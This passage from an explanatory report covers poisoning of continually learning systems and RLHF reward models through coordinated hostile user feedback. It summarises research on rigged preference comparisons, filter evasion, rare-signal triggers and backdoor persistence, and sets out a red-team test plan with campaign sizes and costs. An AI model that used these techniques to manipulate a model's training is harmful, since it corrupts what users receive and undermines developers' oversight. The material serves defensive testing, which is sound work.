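A developer who tests every new version before release would notice the collapse and keep the broken model from users. But restoring the previous version would bring back a model that is still primed to collapse. The developer would have to return to a version from before the preparation began, and might not know when that was. To detect a primed model, the developer could give a copy of each version a few ordinary updates and test it again, but this could miss an attack that depends on one particular batch.

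### Harm that appears suddenly

Damage may rise suddenly as an attack gets stronger. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) analyses a teacher–student model, in which a "teacher" supplies the correct labels, a "student" learns from them one batch at a time, and an attacker changes the labels before they reach the student. The paper proves that the student's accuracy drops abruptly once the attack's strength passes a critical value, and its experiments consistently showed the same drop. "Greedy" attackers, who choose whatever does the most damage at the next step without planning further ahead, could be highly effective.

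Suppose, for example, that a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a single weight. An attack of strength *s* reduces the weight from 1 to 1 − *s*. At *s* = 0.9, the weight is 0.1 and every answer is still correct, but at *s* = 1.1, it is −0.1 and every answer is wrong. A tester who measured only accuracy would see no effect until the classifier failed completely. Recording the weight as well would show it falling toward zero before then.

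Testers should therefore increase the size of the simulated campaign until the system fails. The paper's critical value doesn't apply to real systems, because the analysis includes no defences and assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution.

### Rigging comparisons as the system asks for them

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies a system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that chooses which comparisons to request. The system tries a behaviour, asks people many times whether they prefer it to a fixed reference behaviour, and estimates its reward from the share of comparisons it wins. It then tries the promising behaviours more often.

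The attacker, who can intercept and change people's answers, wants the system to settle on a particular bad behaviour. The attacker leaves comparisons involving that behaviour truthful, but changes the answers about every other behaviour so that each appears to have earned no reward. The bad behaviour then seems to be the best one available.

The researchers tested this in a simulated grid of 11 by 11 squares. Moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down earned 0.2, but under attack the system learned to move down. The attacker also had to change fewer and fewer answers, because once the system ranked down as the best move, it rarely tried anything else. This drop wouldn't appear in a test where the researchers choose all the comparisons in advance.

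Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, which requires a known limit *C* on the number of answers the attacker can change for each behaviour. If the system asks for *m* comparisons, it adjusts the share of wins, *w*, to

*w* + *C*/(*C* + *m*) × (1 − *w*)

For example, if the attacker can change 100 out of 900 answers, the system raises a 40% share of wins to 46%. Behaviours with poor results get the largest increase, so the system gives another chance to a behaviour that the attacker may have suppressed.

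In the simulation, the defended system chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as the original system without an attack. But the attack was tiny. With the settings listed in the paper, the formula for *m* gives about eight trillion comparisons per behaviour, and the attacker could change fewer than one in a million of them. The result is almost no evidence of how the defence would handle a campaign that controls 1% of the answers. In one respect the attack is stronger than most hostile users could manage, because it replaces other people's answers. Neither experiment involved a language model.

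### Which filters hold up

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared four standard defences against an attacker who knows exactly how they work. The learner is a two-label classifier that updates after every example. For each defence, they asked when a simple attack quickly moves the classifier to the attacker's target, and when no attack can move it there.

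| Defence | What the system accepts | When a simple attack works quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Examples whose features are not too large | Always |
| Labelling oracle | Any example of limited size, but somebody else supplies the label | When correctly labelled examples, including very small ones, point towards the target |
| Distance to centroid | Examples close enough to the average for their label | When the permitted distance is larger than the distance from zero to either label's average |
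| Slab | Examples close enough to that average along the line between the two averages | When the permitted range includes zero |

A one-dimensional example shows why zero matters. Suppose positive examples average 2 and negative ones average −2. If the filter accepts examples up to 3 away from the average for their label, an attacker can submit −1 with a positive label, which pushes the classifier the wrong way. If the limit is 1, every accepted positive example lies between 1 and 3, so even one from an attacker pushes the classifier the right way.

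The norm bound fails because it does not depend on labels. The number of examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, so getting 100 times closer to the target takes a fixed number of extra examples. A smaller bound slows the attack but also discards more honest data.

Wang and colleagues tested the three defences other than the labelling oracle on medical records, film reviews and two sets of images. The slab filter was generally the strongest. It could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples, because it restricts only the direction that separates the two labels. When attackers supplied 10% of the stream, errors were usually lowest with a filter set to keep 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters removed so much clean data that the classifier learned slowly.

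Wang and colleagues proved that the difficulty of the task also matters, using two extreme cases. Both use only the norm bound and an attacker who adds one hostile example for every ten honest ones. In the first case, the data have one feature, and any single honest example is enough to teach the classifier the task. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second case, there are 10,000 features, and each honest example concerns only one of them. The attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. The experimental results were consistent with this, with the most errors on film reviews and the fewest on the medical records, which had only nine features.

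These results concern simple linear classifiers, so a developer can't apply them directly to a chatbot. The centroid and slab filters also started from clean data that the attacker couldn't change. If a filter learned its averages from users' feedback, an attack could shift them, as happened with the Community Notes filter.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the harm that any attacker within stated limits can do, so it doesn't depend on which attacks a tester thought to simulate. Most earlier certificates are proved for an attacker who poisons a fixed dataset before training. Bose and colleagues describe their method as the first general one for certifying against an attacker who watches the system learn and adjusts the attack in response.

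In their model, each new data point is hostile with probability ε and honest otherwise. The attacker can see everything that has happened so far and can choose any point from a permitted set, such as the points that would pass a filter. The certificate gives an upper bound on the average harm over a very long time.

The proof has to account for an attacker who accepts little harm today in order to do more later. It does so with a function λ, which gives every possible state of the model a number. The number can represent the harm that the attacker has prepared but not yet caused. If θ is the current model, θ′ the model after the next update and *z* the hostile point the attacker would send, then

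long-run average harm ≤ maximum over θ and *z* of [harm(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

The expression in brackets adds the current harm to the expected change in stored harm. Over a long period, increases and decreases in λ cancel out, so the expression's average equals the average harm. That average can't exceed the expression's largest value, which gives the bound.

The bound is valid for any function λ, but a poor choice makes it too high to be useful. Most of the effort therefore goes into finding a function that gives a low bound and keeps the calculation practical. Bose and colleagues used quadratic functions, which made the calculation practical for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

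### A running average under attack

The one-dimensional running average is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose honest data have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the points come from an attacker who always sends the value 10. As before, each new point moves the estimate towards it by a fraction η of the distance, where η is the learning rate. The hostile points move the average of all incoming data to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. They also make the data more variable, raising the variance from 1 to 1.98. After many updates, the mean squared error of the estimate is

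0.1² + η/(2 − η) × 1.98

The first term comes from the shift in the average and the second from random variation. Without an attack, the error is η/(2 − η).

| Learning rate | No attack | Attacker always sends 10 | Upper bound for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

Learning more slowly reduces the error, because the system averages over more points. But the error can't fall below 0.01, however small the learning rate η is, since a very slow learner still settles on an average of 0.1. A slower learner also takes longer to adjust when the true mean changes. The estimate needs about seven new points to move halfway to the new mean at a learning rate of 0.1, and 69 at a rate of 0.01.

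This is consistent with Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that rapidly falling learning rates are dangerous. A low, constant rate gives every point little influence, while a rate that starts high and falls quickly gives early points a lot of influence and later points too little to correct them.

The last column gives the theorem's bound for all attackers who send values between −10 and 10. It uses λ(θ) = *A*θ², with *A* = 6 for the higher learning rate and *A* = 73 for the lower one. An attacker who adapts can get closer to the bound than one who always sends 10. If the attacker sends 10 whenever the estimate is above zero and −10 whenever it is below, each hostile point pushes the estimate further from the truth. At a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the error to about 0.13. The hostile points also average zero in the long run, so a developer who checked only for a shift in the data's overall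 average would find nothing wrong.

A filter can lower the floor by narrowing the range of values the attacker can use. If the system rejected everything more than three standard deviations from the true mean, a constant attacker could shift the average by only about 0.03, and the floor would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0009. In practice, the system would need a trusted estimate of the mean, because a filter centred on the running average would shift with the attack.

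Bose and colleagues also added random noise to each update as a defence, and report that it greatly reduced the error in a 20-dimensional version of this problem. This is puzzling, because noise that averages zero increases the squared error in this update rule, and an attacker who can see the data could ignore the noise. The paper's formula also gives a higher bound when noise is added. The improvement may therefore depend on the attacker used in the simulation, and a developer should not rely on it.

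### What the certificate leaves out

The attacker in this model chooses what each hostile point contains but not when it arrives. If 1% of points are hostile at random, the chance that ten given points in a row are all hostile is one in 10²⁰. A real group can easily arrange such a burst by voting at the same time, so the certificate doesn't rule out the 65% share in the earlier example. A developer would need to limit the hostile share in every short period, perhaps by capping how much feedback the system accepts from new accounts each hour.

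A limit on average harm can also allow severe harm for a short time. If a model's accuracy fell from 82% to 28% for one update out of every 1,000, its average accuracy would drop by only 0.05 percentage points, but users who relied on that version would still get 28% accuracy. If the attacker supplies more than the assumed share of the data, the certificate no longer applies. The developer has to estimate that share from evidence about accounts and their cost, because it can't be derived mathematically.

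### A certificate for a small reward model

Bose and colleagues tested their method on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, a small language model, to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, which they reduced to the 30 most informative directions. The reward model multiplied the value along each direction by a weight and added the results, and training changed only the weights.

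The developer can adjust two settings, the learning rate and the regularisation, which pulls the weights back towards zero at each update. Stronger regularisation keeps them within a smaller range and so limits how far an attacker can move them, but it also limits what the model can learn from honest users. The method looks for settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certified worst-case loss

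where κ expresses how much performance the developer would give up for protection. In the experiments with HelpSteer, poor settings made the reward model vulnerable to adaptive attackers, while the settings chosen by this method gave lower certified losses. In related experiments with images, where the researchers considered poisoning probabilities from 1% to 5%, the losses from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate.

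The main limitation of the HelpSteer results, which the paper shows only as graphs, is the type of model. The model learns about 30 weights, and the attacker can't change the features that BERT extracts. A modern reward model also adjusts its features during training, and then guides a language model with billions of weights. Bose and colleagues leave such systems to future work. For now, a developer could use a certificate for a small component that learns from users, such as a linear scoring layer on a frozen model, but not for the chatbot as a whole.

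Developers also need to check which harm a certificate limits, since the "Not Interested" filter kept its guarantee while its recommendations got worse.

### What a group can be sure of achieving

Research on algorithmic collective action takes the users' perspective and seeks a lower bound on what a coordinated group can achieve, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound on the harm an attacker can do. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) provided the basic theory.

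In one of their strategies, the members of a group add a rare signal to their data and attach the label they want. The classifier learns to connect the two, and later gives that label to anyone who uses the signal. The fans who put a new song after rare songs in their playlists used a similar idea. If the group supplies a share *c* of the data and the signal occurs naturally in a share *u* of everyone else's, a simplified version of the result for an ideal classifier is

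success rate ≥ 1 − *u* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

A group that controls 1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 99% if only one in 10,000 other people use its signal. The guarantee falls to about 50% if one in 200 use it, and to 1% if one in 100 do, though the group may do better than the guarantee. The formula fits the earlier evidence that rare triggers work better and that an attack's success depends on how much honest data opposes it. Because a group's size alone is a poor measure of its power, a tester should also check how often honest users send anything similar to its signal.

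Real groups make mistakes, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that wrong labels hurt a campaign more than other errors do. It adds that organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. A simulation in which every hostile account follows its instructions perfectly will therefore tend to overstate what a large, loosely organised group can do.

Several groups may also act at once. In experiments with text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group was active. In other cases, one group unintentionally helped the other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived bounds that account for the groups' sizes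 and how closely their goals align. Each group can calculate its own bound with only partial knowledge of the others. The combined damage from two campaigns may differ from the sum of the damage each does alone, so some tests should run both at once.

### Differential privacy as a limit on each account

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whose data it used, but it also limits how much any one user can influence the model. A training method is differentially private at the user level if adding or removing all of one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*ᵇ, where *e* is about 2.718 and *b* is the privacy budget. A smaller *b* gives stronger protection. Developers usually achieve user-level privacy by capping each user's effect on an update and adding enough random noise to hide what remains.

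The limit applies whatever the account sends, so the developer doesn't have to guess the attack. But it weakens quickly when accounts work together, because the factor for *k* accounts is *e*ᵏᵇ. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and a harmful outcome has a probability of 0.1% without any hostile accounts:

| Hostile accounts | Highest possible probability of the harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.27% |
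| 50 | 15% |
| 70 | No useful limit |

A campaign of seventy accounts would be small on most public platforms. A smaller budget would cover more accounts, but it requires more noise, which also obscures honest feedback from small groups of users.

Frequent updates also use up the budget. Under the simplest rule, budgets add up, so a user who contributes to ten updates with a budget of 0.1 each has a total budget of 1. That one account can then have as much influence as ten accounts that each contributed to a single update. A guarantee for individual examples would be weaker still, since one account can send many examples.

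Bose and colleagues cite work on differential privacy that gives statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings. Against coordinated campaigns, differential privacy is most useful when the developer can also make accounts hard to obtain. The guarantee depends on the number of accounts, and differential privacy provides no way to determine whether fifty accounts belong to fifty people or to one.

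## What to check before release, and how to score the result

Two EU laws require some companies to consider how their systems could be manipulated, and several voluntary guides describe how attackers poison training data. Neither law specifies how to simulate a coordinated campaign or how large a campaign a system should withstand, so developers have to design most of the test and choose the pass mark themselves.

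### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. It would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot or video feed. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a hiring program that rejects certain applicants never gets evidence that they would have done well. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise discusses feedback loops under non-adversarial robustness.

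The paragraph on cybersecurity applies more clearly to hostile votes. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. But it doesn't mention groups of users, and its general rule concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". Lawyers could argue about whether that includes people with valid accounts who only use the buttons the developer provided.

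Article 15 contains no test procedure, although it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The duties it imposes don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives the date as 2 August 2028.

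The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to naming coordinated feedback, but its risk assessments are compulsory only for "very large" online platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, reproduced by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), these companies must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article's second paragraph, as quoted by the compliance company Prighter, requires them to analyse the effect of "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, which would presumably include the results of any stress test they relied on.

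On 17 December 2024, the Commission used these rules to open proceedings against TikTok over Romania's presidential election. Its announcement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, lists "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of the recommender systems among the risks under investigation. TikTok's risk assessment devotes eight pages to elections and civic discourse, according to the digital rights group EFF. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that TikTok broke the law, but it suggests that describing a risk may not be enough to satisfy the regulator.

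The companies have little official guidance on how to do the analysis. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, have asked the Commission to clarify which methods it expects, in *From First to Second Iteration*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, for failing to identify best practices in its first report on these risks, even though the DSA requires it to.

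### What the voluntary guides add

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), has no legal force. It warns that attackers can poison human feedback because developers collect it from many people, but it has no separate category for coordinated users. Its general advice on evaluation includes a recommendation that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. It also warns that results from different papers often can't be compared because the papers make different assumptions. A developer who publishes a score should therefore publish the threat model with it.

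The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists 32 tests, including ones for poisoned training sets, poisoned fine-tuning and poisoning of a model while it is running. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. None of the 32 titles mentions user feedback or coordinated groups, so a developer who starts from these tests must also state in the test plan how many accounts act together, what they can do and for how long.

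Another guide, OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, advises developers to restrict access to human-feedback data and reward functions, and to compare a fingerprint of the model's weights with an approved version at each update. The comparison can reveal a swapped or edited weights file but not hostile votes, because those change the weights through the developer's approved training.

ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that includes the 2020 flood of ransomware samples, is more useful for writing the threat model than for running the test. A tester can copy an attack from ATLAS, but still has to decide how large to make the attack and what counts as success.

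### Writing the plan

Suppose a company runs an assistant that retrains every week on 100,000 upvotes and downvotes. The numbers and results in this plan are invented, except for some prices from earlier studies.

The threat model describes a seller who wants the assistant to recommend a little-known sleep supplement to people with insomnia. Each of the seller's accounts can write prompts, cast up to 20 votes a week, and question every new version. They can't see the training data or the model's weights. The campaign lasts four weeks and has a budget of $5,000.

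The plan also records that only about 200 of the honest votes each week concern sleep remedies. A hundred hostile accounts could cast 2,000 votes, which is about 2% of all votes but ten times the honest votes on sleep remedies.

Before testing begins, the company defines six scores. Several use a "clean twin", a copy of the assistant that learns from the same honest votes but is not exposed to the hostile campaign.

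| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Smallest successful campaign | The fewest accounts with which the attack works in an agreed share of runs, and what they cost |
| Attack success by campaign size | The average attack success rate at each size tested |
| Collateral damage | The loss of quality on ordinary questions, compared with the clean twin |
| Honest feedback wrongly discarded | The share of honest votes that the filter removes, overall and on each subject |
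| Time to detection | The time from the first hostile vote to the alarm, and from the first affected release to the alarm |
| Persistence | The number of clean updates after the attack before the attack success rate returns to normal |

### Clean updates, then larger and larger campaigns

The company first trains the assistant 20 times on four weeks of past votes, with no attack. Each run uses a different random seed and a different sample of the votes. The resulting assistants recommend the supplement in 0% to 2% of their answers to 500 questions about insomnia. Before seeing an attacked version, the company decides that an attack succeeds if this rate reaches 10%.

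The company then repeats each clean run with the same seed and honest votes, but adds a campaign. Pairing the runs this way makes small amounts of damage easier to measure. Suppose quality scores vary between clean runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two unrelated runs then has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, that figure falls to 0.32, and the company needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

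The simulated accounts must get the assistant to write the answers they vote on, as real attackers would. With 20 attacked runs at each size, the results might look like this:

| Hostile accounts | Hostile votes per week | Share of all votes | Cost of the campaign | Average attack success rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.2% | $70 | 1% | 0 of 20 |
| 30 | 600 | 0.6% | $210 | 2% | 0 of 20 |
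| 100 | 2,000 | 2% | $700 | 7% | 3 of 20 |
| 300 | 6,000 | 5.7% | $2,100 | 34% | 19 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 16.7% | $7,000 | 81% | 20 of 20 |

If the company requires the attack to work in most runs, the smallest successful campaign has between 100 and 300 accounts, and runs with 150 and 200 accounts would narrow the range. But a seller who fails with 100 accounts can try again. If each attempt costs $700 and works 15% of the time, a success costs about $4,700 on average, which is within the budget. The campaign with 300 accounts looks cheaper, at about $2,200 per success.

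These tests require a lot of training. With four updates per run, 20 runs at each of five sizes plus 20 clean runs add up to 480 updates, as many as the assistant would normally receive in nine years. The company can save money by starting with five runs at each size, then concentrating further runs on the sizes where the result changes.

General quality tests tend to miss targeted attacks, so they can't replace the questions about insomnia. Vassilev and colleagues describe a filter that leaves out a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Votes for the supplement would probably pass this filter unless the accuracy test included questions about sleep remedies.

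The company should also ask about nearby subjects, such as supplements for anxiety, in case the change has spread. It should use a separate set of ordinary questions to measure whether unrelated answers have become worse.

### Accounts, votes and money

The percentage of votes that are hostile is, alone, a poor measure of how difficult a campaign would be. If the assistant became ten times as popular, 6,000 hostile votes would fall from 5.7% of the weekly total to 0.6%, but the seller would still pay $2,100 for the campaign. Its success would then depend partly on how many of the new honest votes were about sleep remedies.

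Accounts, votes and money are linked by a simple formula:

cost = accounts × price per account + total votes × price per vote

The table uses $3 per account and five cents per vote, based on Selvam and colleagues' cost estimates for Community Notes. An account that casts 80 votes over four weeks therefore costs $3 + $4 = $7.

The formula helps the company choose a defence. Suppose the company halves the limit to ten votes per account each week. The seller then needs 600 accounts instead of 300 to cast 6,000 votes, but the total price of the votes stays the same. The campaign's cost rises 43%, from $2,100 to $3,000. If each account cost $100, it would rise 96%, from $31,200 to $61,200. A limit on votes therefore works much better when accounts are expensive, and the company might get more protection from stricter verification than from a lower limit.

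Sun and colleagues assumed the $100 figure. Neither they nor Selvam and colleagues measured what dealers charge for ready-made accounts, and prices can change quickly. The company should collect current asking prices for accounts on its own service and publish the date with the result. It should also report the number of accounts and votes so others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Letting the attackers respond

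So far, the simulated accounts have followed a fixed script. Next, the company gives human testers the seller's budget and lets them change tactics after each weekly release. Some testers know exactly how the filter works, while others start with only ordinary accounts. If only the informed testers succeed, the defence depends on secrecy, and a leak could make it useless.

Suppose the filter removes any account that casts more than half of its votes on one subject. The testers notice this and start casting nine hostile votes and eleven ordinary ones from each account. They now need 667 accounts to cast 6,000 hostile votes a week, so the filter raises the cost of the campaign from $2,100 to about $4,700 but doesn't stop it.

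Making an attack more difficult or expensive can still be worthwhile. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can make an attack require more effort or skill than would-be attackers have. Here, the seller can still afford the campaign, so the company must either strengthen its defence or accept the risk.

The testers should also vary the timing. Casting 6,000 votes in one week takes 300 accounts and costs $1,200 in total. Spreading them over four weeks takes only 75 accounts and costs $525, because the testers can reuse the accounts. A slower campaign gives the company more time to notice it, while a burst just before the weekly training may be over before anyone can react.

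### Honest votes and false alarms

A filter also removes some honest votes when nobody is attacking, so the company should measure how often this happens on the clean runs. If the filter removes 1% of honest votes, it discards 1,000 a week. If it also catches 80% of the 2,000 votes from a campaign with 100 accounts, it removes 1,600 hostile votes, and 38% of all the votes it removes are honest.

The overall error rate can hide serious losses on a particular subject. If the filter wrongly discarded 100 of the 200 honest votes on sleep remedies and no others, it would lose only 0.1% of all honest votes, but half of the evidence that could correct the assistant's advice on that subject.

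A defence can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose a campaign needs at least 300 accounts to beat one filter, which discards 1% of honest votes, and at least 600 to beat a stricter one, which discards 6%. The choice between them depends on how much the company values honest feedback. A third filter that stops only campaigns of up to 250 accounts and discards 2% of honest votes is worse than the first on both scores, so the company can reject it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences in this way, on several measures at once.

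To test detection, the company asks its monitoring team to watch a mix of attacked and clean runs without saying which are which. A team that knows an attack is coming will look harder than usual, and a test with no clean runs can't reveal false alarms. If an alarm has a 5% chance of going off in a week with no attack, the team can expect two or three false alarms a year and may learn to ignore the alarm.

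The table of scores includes two detection times. One is how long the attack went unnoticed, counted from the first hostile vote, and the other is how long users were exposed to its effects, counted from the release of the affected version. If the first hostile vote arrives on a Monday, the affected version is released the following Monday, and the alarm goes off three days later, the detection times are ten days and three days.

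The company must also report the runs in which nobody noticed the attack. If the team finds 12 of 20 campaigns after an average of two weeks and misses the other eight, reporting "two weeks to detection" would be misleading. Reporting the share of all 20 campaigns found by the end of each week would be fairer.

### Rollback and recovery

Once the alarm goes off, the company has to restore a good version of the assistant. Suppose a campaign with 300 accounts began in week three and the team discovers it at the end of week six. Going back to the version from week two removes the attack's effects, but also everything the assistant has since learned from about 400,000 honest votes. To keep that progress, the company must retrain the week-two version on only the honest votes.

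This works only if the company has kept the old version and a record of which account cast each vote. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack back to the training examples that caused it. They also distinguish two ways to remove data from a model. Exact methods retrain it from scratch or from a saved version, while approximate methods adjust the weights to cancel the data's influence. These approximate methods may need less computation but give weaker guarantees. They were designed to protect privacy, so the company would have to test whether they also remove the effects of an attack.

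The earlier results show roughly how good the tracing has to be. The campaign cast 24,000 hostile votes in four weeks, an average of 6,000 a week. If the company finds 90% of them, 600 a week remain, as many as in the campaign with 30 accounts, which failed in all 20 runs. If it finds only 60%, 2,400 a week remain, more than in the campaign with 100 accounts, which sometimes succeeded. The remaining votes may also be unusually effective, since they are the ones the search missed. The company therefore needs to retrain the assistant and test it instead of relying on this estimate.

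A recovered version passes if its scores fall within the range of the clean runs. The test should also include a small new campaign against both the recovered version and its clean twin, because in some of the poisoning experiments, an attack that had apparently disappeared made a later one easier. If 30 accounts can change the recovered version but not the clean twin, the recovery is incomplete.

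The company should separately measure how long an attack's effects last, by letting some attacked versions keep learning from honest votes without a rollback. Suppose the campaign with 300 accounts raised the recommendation rate to 34%, or 33 percentage points above normal, and the excess shrinks by a fifth each week. The excess would take 16 weeks to fall below one percentage point, four times as long as the campaign lasted.

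An attack's effects may fade faster or more slowly than this. Vassilev and colleagues report that in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, most backdoors disappear if the hostile devices stop taking part. But backdoors last longer when attackers place them in the parts of the model that training uses least. Waiting for honest feedback to repair the damage is therefore a poor recovery plan unless the company has tested it.

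### What a pass means

Before the final tests, the company sets a limit for each score. It might require that no attack within the $5,000 budget succeed in 60 runs, and that the filter discard no more than 1% of honest votes overall or 5% on any one subject. The assistant in the example would fail because campaigns costing $700 and $2,100 both worked.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent runs is

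(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack's true success rate is 14%, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 runs is about 5%. Twenty runs without a success therefore rule out rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, but a rate of 10% would still be quite possible. If 60 runs produce no successes, the upper limit falls to 5%, and if 299 produce none, it falls to 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates this limit.

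A 5% success rate may be too high if attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker who tries once a month has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

Results with a few successes are uncertain too. The three successes in 20 runs with 100 accounts are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%. At 38%, a success would cost about $1,800, less than the estimate for the campaign with 300 accounts. The company would need more runs to know which campaign costs less per success.

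These calculations require independent runs. Asking one trained assistant 500 questions measures that assistant precisely, but counts as only one run of the attack. The runs should also vary the honest votes, the random seed and the wording of the hostile prompts. If 60 runs use only three sets of prompts, and the prompts alone determine whether the attack works, the company has in effect done three tests. Even if the attack failed in all three, that would rule out only success rates above 63%.

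Repeating the test until the system passes also makes the system look more resistant than it is. If an attack changes the system in 10% of runs, the system has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs unchanged. If the company makes five rounds of ineffective changes and repeats the 20-run test after each, the system has a 48% chance of passing at least once. The final test should therefore use new runs and some attacks that nobody used while improving the defence.

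The confidence level applies only to the attacks in the test, so the company should repeat the plan for each kind of harm it considers serious, using different testers where possible.

The company can't repeat the full test every week, but it can run a shorter check on each new version, as Cursor does, and include questions about subjects that received unusual votes. It should rerun the full test whenever it changes the filter, the vote limit or the weight it gives to votes, because the earlier result no longer applies.
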